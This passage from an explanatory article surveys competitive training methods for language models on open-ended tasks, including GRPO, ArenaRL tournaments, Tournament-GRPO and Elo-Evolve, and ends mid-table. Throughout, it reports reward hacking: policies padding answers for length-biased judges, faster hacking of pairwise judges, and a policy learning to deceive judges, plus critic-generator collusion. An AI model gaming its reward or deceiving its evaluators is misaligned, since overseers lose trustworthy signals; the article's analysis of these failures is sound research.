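# Turning open-ended tasks into competitive games for AI training feedback

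## What it takes to turn an open-ended task into a game

Competitive training is a family of methods for improving language models on tasks that have no answer key. The model writes an essay, a research report or a travel plan, an opponent writes a rival version or attacks the first one, and the model learns from the result of the contest. The idea comes from board games, where programs became stronger than any human by playing against themselves. It is attractive because much of what people want from a language model is open-ended. A request for a holiday itinerary, for example, has many good answers and no single correct one. *SCOPE* (2026), which proposes a competitive training method, notes that rules can't check the answers to such a request.

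### Learning from a reward

These contests provide feedback for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a set of probabilities. The model, viewed as a rule for producing outputs, is called the *policy*. A person or system then gives the finished output a numerical score, called the *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. This process requires a way to score outputs, but nobody has to show the model a correct answer.

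One reward in isolation carries little information, since 7 out of 10 may be a poor result on an easy prompt and a fine one on a hard prompt. Many training runs therefore sample a group of attempts at the same prompt and compare them with one another. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) describes as the "workhorse" for improving reasoning in language models. GRPO turns each reward into an *advantage*:

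A = (r − mean) / spread

Here r is the attempt's reward, the mean is the group's average, and the spread is the group's standard deviation. If a model makes four attempts at an algebra problem and only the first is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a spread of 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the tokens of the correct attempt more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. If two of the four were right, the advantages would be +1 and −1, so a success counts for more when it is rare. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *RePO* (2025) lists this as a known weakness of GRPO on problems that are much too easy or much too hard.

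Groups are larger than four in practice. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, used 64 attempts per question. GRPO also discourages large changes to the policy. It limits how much a single update can gain by shifting a token's probability, and it usually penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

The same arithmetic causes a problem for essays. Suppose a judge, the model or person that decides which attempt is better, marks four essays 7.9, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.1. The advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Marks of 5, 7, 7 and 9 would produce the same advantages. Because the marks are divided by their spread, a difference of a tenth of a point can change the policy as much as a large difference in quality.

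### Rewards from programs and rewards from judges

When a program can check the answer, the training method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models after their initial training on large amounts of text. Its reward function gave 10 points for a verifiably correct response and 0 otherwise. The team used about 30,000 prompts from two math datasets and a set of instructions with constraints a program can test. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, rose from 84.3 to 87.6. Adding a learned model's score to the reward from the check seemed mostly to add noise.

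A few months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied GRPO with rule-based rewards on a larger scale, with 16 attempts per question. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Such test runs and reference answers are *outside checks*, sources of truth that no player can change.

For everything else, the common substitute is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as using AI judges to replace some of the human comparisons. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) describes one version. A feedback model receives a question, two responses and a written principle, and the researchers record the probability it assigns to each response being better. They then train a second model, the preference model, to give responses scores that predict those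 judgements. Finally, they train the policy to produce responses that score higher.

A learned score is vulnerable to *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing the intended task better. For example, if a judge gives longer answers higher scores, the model can pad its answers. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking in large training runs. It had no alternative for general requests, so it used preference-based rewards, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to hacking.

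*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem by comparison with RLVR, which maximises a function V(x, y) that returns 1 or 0 for output y on input x, without bias and with almost no computation. An essay has some quality Q(x, y), but nobody can compute it. Any stand-in for Q has its own biases and requires extra computation on every attempt, and the policy can't be expected to become more competent than its grader.

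### What Go supplies and an essay does not

One thing Go gives a learning program is a settled outcome. AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained on Go, chess and shogi, played each game to its end, and the rules then scored the final position as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero started with no knowledge of the games beyond their rules and overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, within four hours of training.

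The other is an opponent that improves as the learner does. AlphaZero always played against the latest version of its own network. This is a form of *self-play*, training in which the opponent is the same model, a copy of it or an earlier version. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the opponent's role with a solitaire version of Go, in which a single player places black stones to surround as much of the board as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and a program that has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones creates a problem that has occupied people for millennia. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) describes the benefit as a natural curriculum, because an opponent of equal skill is neither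 too easy nor too hard at any stage.

An adapting opponent does not guarantee progress, though. Leibo and colleagues warn that in a game like rock-paper-scissors, players can adapt to each other forever and keep returning to where they started. Bansal and colleagues trained simulated bodies to wrestle and race, and found that when each side always faced the newest version of its opponent, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Drawing opponents at random from older versions worked much better.

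Turning essay writing into a contest provides an opponent that adapts, but no rules determine the winner, so someone or something must judge the essays. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposes training AI systems by having them debate each other, treats AlphaZero as a debater, with the rules of Go as the judge.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one model alternates between two roles. As Challenger it writes instructions, and as Solver it answers them. A separate reward model scores the answers, and Challenger loses whatever Solver gains. Challenger's instructions got harder during training. After 500 rounds it wrote a question about Montessori classrooms, and after 1,500 it wrote a request for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters. But some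 runs degenerated into nonsense, and with one particular reward model, Solver began answering most queries in Python code, whether or not code helped.

The researchers fixed this by having the original, untrained copy of the model rate each exchange for quality on a seven-point scale and adding that rating to both players' rewards. Training could then run more or less indefinitely. In their main experiment, which used a different reward model, the version without the quality rating did almost as well, beating the starting model 40.1% of the time, compared with 40.6% for the version with it. A harder opponent was available in all of these runs, so the difference between the good and bad ones seems to have come from the scoring.

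### Who decides

Researchers have filled the role of judge in at least six ways. Below, the *generator* is the player that does the task, and the *critic* is a player rewarded for finding fault with the generator's output or for distinguishing it from someone else's.

- A judge's preference. A model reads competing attempts and picks the better. ArenaRL uses such verdicts to rank a model's own attempts in a tournament; Elo-Evolve uses them in matches against opponents chosen by Elo rating, a single number for playing strength that rises with wins and falls with losses.
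- A checkable claim. In RLAC the critic must name a specific flaw, and an outside check settles whether the flaw is there.
- An expert's example. RARO puts the model's answer next to an expert's, and a critic tries to tell which is which.
- A role assigned by the environment. In SpyRL, the system that Wang and colleagues built, one player works from a damaged copy of the source material and the players vote on who it was.
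- A verifier trained on known answers. In prover-verifier games a small model learns to say whether a solution is correct, and a stronger model learns to write solutions that the small one can check.
- A weaker judge who hears both sides. This is debate, which Google DeepMind put to an experimental test in 2026.

A bare preference has no outside check. When a critic has to pick out the expert's text, or voters have to pick out the player who lacked information, the trainer always knows whether they got it right. But the trainer knows only who wrote the text or who lacked information, not how good the work is. These games reward quality only on the assumption that better work is harder to pick out, and a generator that found some other way to blend in would earn the same reward. A verifier trained on known answers learns from labels of correctness itself, but those labels exist only for problems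 that somebody has already solved. On a new problem, the verifier's output is a model's opinion, with no known answer to check it against.

### Payoffs and resting points

Two ideas from game theory help predict where a contest will lead. In a *constant-sum game*, the players' rewards always add up to the same number, so one player gains only what another loses. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), for example, if a judge sides with the first of two debaters with probability p, their expected payoffs are p and 1 − p, which add up to 1 whatever they argue. When the total is zero, as in chess with a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, the game is *zero-sum*.

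Many contests look constant-sum but are not. In one of the races that Bansal and colleagues designed, the winner got +1,000 and the loser −1,000, but if neither runner reached its goal, both got −1,000. The rewards could therefore add up to 0 or −2,000, and the two opponents had a shared interest in somebody finishing. Shared interests make room for *collusion*, in which players that are meant to check each other both gain by not checking. In a constant-sum game, two players cannot both gain this way. Kuba and colleagues added a quality score to both sides' rewards, which meant their game was no longer constant-sum.

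A set of strategies is an *equilibrium* if no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to throw each shape a third of the time, because every choice does equally well against such an opponent. An equilibrium isn't necessarily good for anyone outside the game. For example, if a generator and a critic both earn a point whenever the critic reports no fault, it is an equilibrium for the critic never to report a fault, whatever the generator produces.

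### From backgammon to debate

TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro described in 1995, learned backgammon by self-play and was the first program to compete with human experts at the game. In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues applied competition to generating realistic images, a task with no rules of play. One network produced samples and a second tried to tell them from real data. At equilibrium, the generated samples match the real distribution, and the second network can do no better than give every sample a probability of one half of being real. The trainer always knew which samples were real, so the game had an outside check built in. AlphaGo followed in 2016 and learned at first from databases of human games. AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, and *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong.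 The 2018 debate proposal replaced the rules with a human judge, and the debates were eventually to be held in natural language.

### Sharper feedback or new ways to cheat

Competition may make the feedback more accurate, but it may also open new ways to score without merit. The case for competition starts with Go. A novice cannot tell whether a professional's move is good, but can watch the game to its end and count the score, which reflects the quality of play because the opponent's replies have exploited any weak moves. Irving and colleagues hoped that arguments would work the same way. Their central claim was that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they said that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

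Competition may not improve quality, because a contest rewards players for beating their opponent in the judge's opinion. Two excellent essays split the same total reward as two terrible ones. If the judge favors length, the player who pads wins, the other learns to pad, and the essays get longer instead of better.

Judges can be misled by length, formatting or tone. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 150 examples of reward hacking through these features. Without a rubric (a written list of criteria), the models preferred the right response between 36% and 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With one, they did so between 64% and 84% of the time. Because every example involved reward hacking, the figures do not measure how often a judge errs on an ordinary essay. But training pushes a policy towards whatever scores well,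 including responses that exploit the judge, and even the best judge with a rubric was wrong on about one example in six. Yu and colleagues also surveyed the field and found that research on self-play in language models remains concentrated in domains where a program can check the answer, so evidence on how contests fare under these conditions is fairly thin.

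## Ranking a model's own attempts in a tournament (ArenaRL)

ArenaRL is a training method in which a model makes several attempts at one task and a judge model compares them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. Each attempt's finishing place determines its reward. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba published the method in January 2026. They designed it for agents, which are language models that take many steps before answering, such as searching the web or looking up train times. The judge's preference decides every match, with no outside check. The researchers hope that the judge gives more useful verdicts when it compares attempts than when it scores them one at a time.

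### Good attempts with nearly equal scores

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness in scoring attempts one at a time. As a policy improves, its attempts at a task become more alike, and the judge gives them all similar scores, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. The judge can also give the same attempt different scores on different readings. When the team repeatedly scored a group of attempts from one training run, a single attempt's score varied about as much between readings as scores varied between attempts. GRPO then magnifies the differences in score, as with the essays marked 7.9 to 8.1, so if those differences are mostly noise, the training signal is too.

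*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) independently measured how much a judge's rewards vary across repeated evaluations. The judge assigned rewards to the same answers four times, using 500 prompts with eight answers each. The rewards' average variance across the repeats was 0.026 when the judge scored the answers separately and 0.016 when it ranked each group together.

Steadier verdicts are not necessarily more accurate, since a judge that always preferred the longer answer would also be steady. But there is some evidence that comparisons improve accuracy too. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Hao Yu (2026) found that language-model judges were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate when comparing two outcomes than when scoring each alone. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) tested judges on pieces of mathematical and logical reasoning, treating a stronger model's annotations as correct. Small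 judges were close to guessing when they scored one piece at a time, and did much better with pairs. Yu found a larger gain for the stronger judge, while in the other experiment the small judges had the most to gain.

### The bracket

In ArenaRL, the model generates one attempt in each group greedily, always picking the most probable next token. It samples the others with some randomness so that they differ. The greedy attempt serves as an *anchor*, a common opponent for all the others.

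For each comparison, the judge reads the user's request, a rubric and both attempts, including their reasoning and calls to outside tools. It scores each attempt, then scores both again with their order swapped, because language-model judges can favor a text based on its position. The attempt with the higher total score wins.

With eight attempts, the tournament runs as follows:

1. The judge compares each of the other seven attempts with the anchor. Their scores, together with the anchor's average score, give a provisional order, or seeding.
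2. The first seed meets the eighth, the second meets the seventh, and so on. The bracket keeps the top two seeds apart until the final.
3. The loser of each match goes out. Attempts that go out in the same round are ordered by the scores they have accumulated.

Without seeding, two of the best attempts might meet in the first round, and the loser would finish in the bottom half. With eight attempts, seeding takes seven comparisons and the knockout takes another seven, 14 in total. A round robin, in which every attempt meets every other, takes 28. The saving grows with the size of the group. With 16 attempts, seeding and the knockout take 30 comparisons, while a round robin takes 120.

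### From finishing places to advantages

The method gives the winner rank 0 and the last attempt rank N − 1, where N is the size of the group, and converts ranks into rewards:

r = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

For eight attempts, the rewards run in equal steps from 1 down to 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. GRPO's formula then gives the winner an advantage of about +1.53, and the next three attempts get about +1.09, +0.65 and +0.22. The bottom four get about −0.22, −0.65, −1.09 and −1.53. The judge's tendency to bunch its scores no longer matters, because the advantages depend only on the order of the attempts.

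But every group of eight gets these same advantages, even if all its attempts are equally good. If a scoring judge gave all eight the same mark, the policy would rightly learn nothing. ArenaRL's tournament always produces a winner. When the totals in a match are equal, the attempt listed second wins, which in the first round is the lower seed. Noise can therefore still drive training, with advantages as large as those given for real differences in quality.

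A single wrong verdict can also lead training to make the best of the eight attempts less probable, because an attempt that loses its first match can finish no higher than fifth, where its advantage is −0.22.

The damage this does depends on the kind of mistake. Yu analyzed a simpler scheme, in which an attempt's advantage is its average result against the others. If a judge errs mostly on near-ties, or favors whatever it reads first, the expected update still points the right way, although individual updates become noisier. If the judge gets a random quarter of all comparisons wrong, including clear ones, the signal halves. These results don't carry over exactly to a knockout, where each verdict also affects which attempts meet next.

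They also don't cover a judge that decides near-ties by an irrelevant feature of the text. If it always picks the longer of two equally good travel plans, the errors don't cancel, and rank-based rewards push the policy towards longer plans as strongly as if those plans were much better.

Even unbiased noise can slow learning. Yu trained policies to land a craft using a language-model judge's comparisons. These policies landed far less often than policies trained on error-free comparisons, because most early attempts failed about equally badly and the judge could barely tell them apart.

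Ranks also discard the size of a win. Yu gives the example of a choice between a certain payoff of 0 and a gamble that pays 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. The gamble loses 1.1 on average but wins 90% of comparisons, so training on comparisons favors it. A travel planner trained this way could favor itineraries that are usually slightly better but occasionally leave someone stranded. GRPO with ordinary scores also favored the gamble in Yu's tests, because it too divides by the group's spread.

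### Results on travel plans and research reports

Zhang and colleagues built two benchmarks. Open-Travel has 250 test requests, such as planning a day trip or comparing ways to travel. Open-DeepResearch has 100 requests for reports and explanations that require searching the web. They first trained the policy, Qwen3-8B (about 8 billion parameters), on a few thousand worked examples for each benchmark. The score is a win rate, which measures how often judge models prefer the policy's output to a baseline output from a strong commercial model, excluding ties.

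The team first compared five tournament formats on Open-Travel, with groups of eight. Before reinforcement learning, the policy's mean win rate was 16.4%.

| Format | Comparisons per group | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor only: each attempt meets the greedy one | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system: attempts with equal records meet, for three rounds | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination: two losses to go out, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
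| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeded elimination used half as many comparisons as the round robin and did about as well. With 250 test requests, sampling error alone is about three points, so the order of the other formats is less certain. Group size made a larger difference, with a win rate of 20.8% for groups of two and 41.8% for groups of 16. The researchers suggest that a larger group is more likely to contain an excellent attempt for the model to learn from.

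ArenaRL's 41.8% on Open-Travel came from training with groups of 16 attempts. GRPO with one-at-a-time scores reached 16.4%, no improvement over training on the worked examples alone. On Open-DeepResearch, with groups of eight, ArenaRL reached 64.3% and GRPO 25.2%. ArenaRL also produced a valid answer 99% of the time, against 17% for GRPO. Most of the invalid attempts failed because the model filled its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, before finishing.

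The research win rates count only valid outputs, so GRPO's 25.2% is based on 17 reports. If a missing report counted as a loss, GRPO's win rate would be about 4%, the starting model's about 5% and ArenaRL's about 64%. By that measure, GRPO made the model slightly worse, and much of ArenaRL's advantage came from learning to finish its reports. ArenaRL's lead was smaller on three public writing benchmarks, where it averaged 80.3 points, compared with 73.6 for GRPO and 72.2 for the starting model.

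All of these figures depend on language models as evaluators. Qwen3-Max and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 assessed the travel plans and research reports, and Qwen3-Max was also the judge during training. The researchers compared the models' verdicts with human ones and found 73.9% agreement, which they took as evidence that ArenaRL had not simply learned the training judge's preferences. This is only partly reassuring, because people disagreed with about one verdict in four, and the overall rate does not show whether the evaluators tended to favor the trained model in those cases.

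### What the judge sees, and what it can credit

In the main comparison, ArenaRL's judge read the reasoning and tool calls as well as the answer, while GRPO's judge read only the answer. ArenaRL's better results might therefore have come from the extra information instead of the tournament.

*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Alibaba in September 2026, helps separate the effect of comparing answers from the effect of showing the judge the process. It tested two other methods that compare only final answers. On Open-Travel, Pref-GRPO, which compares every pair in the group, reached 32.2%, and Writing-Zero, which compares answers with a randomly chosen reference, reached 25.8%. GRPO's judge had also seen only answers, so comparison by itself seems to account for roughly 16 of the 25 points between GRPO and ArenaRL. Pref-GRPO also produced valid research reports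 96% of the time, so the policy could learn to finish without the judge seeing the process.

ArenaRL gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, so a pointless search in a winning attempt gets as much credit as the one that found the right train. ArenaFlow addresses this by having the judge also name the steps that won the match. If the attempt's overall advantage is positive, ArenaFlow increases the advantage of those steps, up to double. Steps that won matches in later rounds count for more, because the opponents there were stronger.

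The judge also writes down reusable strategies, such as checking whether an entrance ticket includes the cable car. ArenaFlow stores these in a memory, adds the three most promising to the prompt for each new task, and drops strategies that repeatedly fail to help.

On Open-Travel, ArenaFlow reached 55.4%, compared with 35.9% for ArenaRL, when both trained without worked examples. Without the memory, ArenaFlow reached only 41.2%. Most of the gain therefore depended on giving the policy written advice, and a smaller part on crediting individual steps. The extra feedback required few additional calls to language models. For eight groups of 16 attempts, ArenaFlow made 248 calls, compared with 240 for ArenaRL and 960 for Pref-GRPO.

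The researchers also asked three human annotators to label the decisive steps in 200 comparisons. The judge's choices matched theirs fairly well. It found 76.8% of the steps they labeled, and 82.4% of the steps it chose were ones they had labeled.

### Repeated tournaments against every possible pair

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) provides a test from outside Alibaba. A 7-billion-parameter policy model wrote eight research reports for each question, and a 72-billion-parameter judge decided between them. All the methods compared used the same judge and training data and differed only in how they turned the judge's feedback into rewards.

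Their tournament has no anchor or seeding. It shuffles the reports into groups of two or four, and the judge picks one winner from each pair or two from each four. Winners earn a point and advance. The tournament runs again with a new shuffle, up to eight times, so that one unlucky draw matters less. The method rescales the reports' totals so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0, then adds a point for correct formatting. The rescaling can still turn small, accidental differences between equally good reports into large ones.

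On Deep Research Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, the best tournament scored 52.28 after one pass through the training data. Exhaustive pairwise comparison, which rewards each report with its win rate against the other seven, scored 46.25. The best method that scored reports separately reached 42.79. After a second pass, the best tournament scored 55.09 and exhaustive comparison 50.57. GDPO, which scores reports separately, reached 50.71, about the same as exhaustive comparison.

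Surprisingly, a tournament with 21 comparisons beat a method that uses all 28. Selection may explain part of this, because the researchers tried ten tournament designs, generally with one training run each. The best design after one pass was not the best after two. One design rose from 41.17 to 55.09, while the early leader fell from 52.28 to 47.81. The ten designs averaged about 47.1 after one pass and 51.8 after two, only about a point above exhaustive comparison each time.

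The way points are spread across ranks could also matter. In a single knockout of eight, the winner earns three points, the runner-up two, the losing semifinalists one each and the other four none. This rewards the best report more strongly than evenly spaced ranks do. Position bias may also have added noise to the exhaustive method, which used 28 calls for 28 pairs, so the judge saw each pair in only one order.

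Tournaments still had an advantage when a different judge model assessed the policies after one pass. The four tournaments it assessed, which compared reports in groups of four, scored between 38.6 and 43.1, against 35.5 for exhaustive comparison and at most 33.5 for separate scoring. However, the previous best of the four came second. The margins were much smaller on HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, where tournaments scored 51.1 to 52.5, exhaustive comparison 51.7 and the best separate scoring method 50.6.

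These results support comparing attempts over scoring them separately more strongly than they support any particular bracket. The clearest benefit of a tournament over exhaustive comparison is speed. Training took 68 hours with the early leader and 89 with exhaustive comparison, though separate scoring took only 11.

### Faster reward hacking on mathematics

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) mainly studied debate, but it also tested showing the judge two solutions to a mathematics problem instead of one, and found that this made things worse. The researchers used reference answers to measure accuracy and kept them out of the reward.

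In the ordinary version, the judge read one solution and voted several times on whether its final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes that said it was. In the pairwise version, the judge read two solutions and picked the better one, which earned 1 while the other earned 0. Both versions used the same total number of judgments. The researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution next to a wrong one would make the judge harder to fool.

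The policy hacked the pairwise judge faster. Kenton and colleagues concluded that comparison trained the policy more efficiently towards what the judge preferred, but that the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. The experiment was preliminary and did not use separate questions for training and validation.

The results may conflict less than they seem to, because the two sides measured different things. DeepMind could check the policy's answers against the truth, while ArenaRL and its successors relied mostly on the preferences of language models. A method that trains a policy efficiently towards a judge's preferences will raise its win rate with similar judges, whether or not its answers improve. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a policy could learn to deceive its judge in ways that also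 fooled other, stronger judges, and so earn high scores on a popular benchmark. Changing the evaluator, as Yang and colleagues did, therefore doesn't rule out hacking. ArenaRL's human check is more informative here, despite its limits.

The tasks also differ in how often one attempt is really better than another. DeepMind's policy began with an accuracy of roughly 65%. If two solutions were independently right 65% of the time, both would be right or both wrong in about 55% of pairs. The true share is probably higher, because some problems are easier than others. In those pairs, the judge can't choose between the solutions on correctness, yet one earns 1 and the other 0, so style can decide the reward. A judge that considers one solution at a time can approve both or reject both. Travel plans and reports vary by degrees, so one is more often better in a way that matters, and qualities such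 as clear organization are part of what the user wants.

The judge's strength is probably another factor. DeepMind deliberately used a judge that the policy would soon surpass. Alibaba used one of its strongest models to judge an 8-billion-parameter policy, and the judge in Tournament-GRPO was about ten times the size of the policy. A stronger judge is more likely to detect a real difference and less likely to base its choice on a superficial one. ArenaRL's judge also had a detailed rubric and compared every pair in both orders.

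DeepMind tested single comparisons between two solutions, without a bracket. The closest version of ArenaRL, which used groups of two, raised the win rate on Open-Travel by only 4.4 points. A seeded tournament on mathematics problems, with the answers hidden from a weak judge, would help show whether ranking a larger group protects against hacking or just speeds it up.

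## Playing against opponents chosen by Elo rating (Elo-Evolve)

Elo-Evolve is a training method in which a language model competes against other models and a judge decides whose answer is better. It uses Elo ratings to choose opponents about as strong as the model being trained. ArenaRL compares a model's attempts with one another, so an attempt can win by being the best of a poor group, whereas in Elo-Evolve it has to beat another model's answer. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues at Zuoyebang, a Chinese education company, published the method in *Elo-Evolve* (February 2026) and tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model.

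### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo devised the rating system for chess. It predicts a player's chance of winning from the difference between two ratings:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R) / 400))

Here R is the player's own rating. Equal ratings give a chance of 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91, or odds of ten to one. After the match, the player's rating changes according to how surprising the result was:

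new R = R + K × (S − E)

S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how much one result can change the rating. Elo-Evolve uses a K of 32. If a player rated 1350 meets one rated 1400, a win adds 18 points to the first player's rating and a loss subtracts 14. Against an opponent rated 2000, a win adds 31 points and a loss subtracts less than one.

### A round of training

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, started with a rating of 1350. Its three opponents came from the same family of models, and the researchers chose their starting ratings by estimating how capable each one was. For each prompt, training works as follows:

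1. The policy writes a group of attempts.
2. The program draws one opponent at random, with a probability proportional to exp(−|R − R_opponent| / T). T is called the temperature. A low temperature favors the opponent with the closest rating, and a high one makes the draw nearly even.
3. The program looks up that opponent's answer to the prompt, which the researchers generated and stored before training.
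4. A judge model, Qwen3-14B, compares each attempt with the stored answer. A win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns 0.
5. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages and updates the policy. The results also update the policy's rating.

The table shows the position at the start of training, with a temperature of 200. The last column assumes groups of eight attempts that win or lose independently.

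| Opponent | Rating | Policy's expected win rate | Chance of being drawn | Chance that all eight attempts lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1400 | 0.43 | 78.6% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1700 | 0.12 | 17.5% | 37% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2000 | 0.02 | 3.9% | 83% |

The policy learns more from close matches because it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt loses. As the last column shows, this would happen in about five of every six groups against the opponent rated 2000, but almost never against the one rated 1400. In practice, all the attempts in a group face the same stored answer, so they probably win or lose together more often than the table suggests.

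As its rating rises, the policy draws stronger opponents more often. With a temperature of 200, the 14B model's share of matches fell from 78% to 3% over training, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 3% to 78%. The 32B model's share rose to 70% during training, then fell to 10%.

Zhao and colleagues call the method co-evolutionary, but the opponents never change, and the published algorithm updates only the policy's rating. Part of the rise in that rating may therefore just correct the initial guesses. The policy also became stronger than its opponents. Its final rating of about 2300 implies that it beat even Qwen3-8B 85% of the time. At that rate, all eight attempts would win in about 27% of groups, and the policy would again learn nothing from those groups. AlphaZero avoided this problem through self-play.

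### Results after 500 steps

The researchers compared Elo-Evolve with three alternatives. One used GRPO with scores from a reward model. Another learned from wins and losses, as Elo-Evolve does, but kept the same opponent throughout. The third was their own version of *Direct Nash Optimization*, which learns from pairs of winning and losing answers.

Elo-Evolve reports results on two benchmarks. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares the tested model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4-Turbo's answers. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer the tested model's answers if both answers were equally long. In MT-Bench, a judge model scores conversations out of 10.

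| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.35% | 33.59% | 7.84 |
| Scores from a reward model | 49.01% | 37.41% | 7.79 |
| Always against Qwen2.5-14B | 48.20% | 35.84% | 7.99 |
| Always against Qwen2.5-32B | 51.18% | 35.55% | 7.89 |
| Always against Qwen3-8B | 46.46% | 34.26% | 7.86 |
| Elo-Evolve | 51.18% | 38.03% | 7.82 |

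Elo-Evolve beat ordinary scoring by 2.2 points in win rate, 0.6 points in length-controlled win rate and 0.03 points on MT-Bench. With 805 instructions, the sampling error on a single win rate is up to 1.8 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Elo-Evolve did no better in raw win rate than training against the 32B model alone, and its MT-Bench score was slightly below the starting model's.

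Elo-Evolve's lead over scoring was larger early on, with 46.2% against 41.3% after 100 steps. But training against the 14B model alone had reached 46.4% by then, so choosing opponents by rating does not explain the faster start. Competition might explain it, but so might a better judge, since the scores came from a different model, WorldPM.

The judge was not very accurate. Zhao and colleagues tested it on creative writing that human experts had rated from 1 to 5. When two texts' ratings differed by one point, the judge preferred the higher-rated text 55% of the time. Its accuracy was about 64% for differences of two or three points and 56% for differences of four, though only 53 pairs differed by that much. The researchers calculated that the judge's comparisons were 4.5 times less noisy than its scores, but the scores were a weak baseline because they had almost no correlation with the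 experts' ratings.

### Longer answers and weaker opponents

Elo-Evolve raised the raw win rate by 18 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 4, so much of the apparent improvement seems to come from longer answers. The researchers had tried to prevent this by giving a score of 0 to any attempt more than 300 words longer than the opponent's answer, whatever the judge preferred. However, an attempt 250 words longer could still win because of its length.

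The 300-word rule also makes the permitted length depend on the opponent. This may help explain a surprising result from training against Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is much weaker than the policy. The length-controlled win rate reached 37.2% after 100 steps and 37.5% after 300, higher than in any other run at those points, including Elo-Evolve's 36.1% and 35.0%. The raw win rates were only one or two points higher than the length-controlled ones, so the policy apparently had not learned to win by writing longer answers. If the small model wrote short answers, the rule would have kept the policy's answers short too.

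By step 500, this run's length-controlled win rate had fallen to 35.7%, below Elo-Evolve's. Still, the result counts against the idea that an opponent of similar strength is always the best one to train against. The policy should have won most of its matches against such a weak model, which would have left many groups with no advantage to learn from.

### The late drop on MT-Bench

Elo-Evolve's MT-Bench score fell from 8.04 after 300 steps to 7.82 after 500. By step 500 the policy mostly faced Qwen3-8B, whose score Zhao and colleagues say had fallen from 8.15 to 7.86. They attribute the policy's decline to adapting to this weaker opponent.

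This explanation can't be right, because Qwen3-8B wasn't being trained and its answers had been stored before the first step. The two scores are those of the 7-billion-parameter model trained only against Qwen3-8B, at steps 300 and 500.

Most of the other runs also declined over the same period. The policy trained against the 1.5B model fell from 8.13 to 7.76, and the one trained on scores without an opponent fell from 7.91 to 7.79. A shared cause is more likely, such as chance variation in the benchmark or too much training towards a judge's preferences.

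The researchers give the same explanation for a larger failure. With a temperature of 20, the policy almost always faced the opponent with the nearest rating, and eventually faced only Qwen3-8B. Its AlpacaEval win rate dropped from 50.8% to 43.6% at step 900. Yet this run ended with the highest Elo rating, 2400, compared with 2300 at a temperature of 200 and 2000 at a temperature of 2000. The rating measures success against the stored answers, as scored by the training judge. A policy learning to exploit that judge would show the same pattern, with its rating rising while its performance elsewhere fell.

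### What one number cannot express

Elo ratings put all players in a single order. If A has a higher rating than B and B has a higher rating than C, the system must predict that A will usually beat C. But real preferences can form a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

A cycle can arise even if the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose three models write travel plans, and the judge prefers whichever of two plans is better on at least two of three criteria:

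| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
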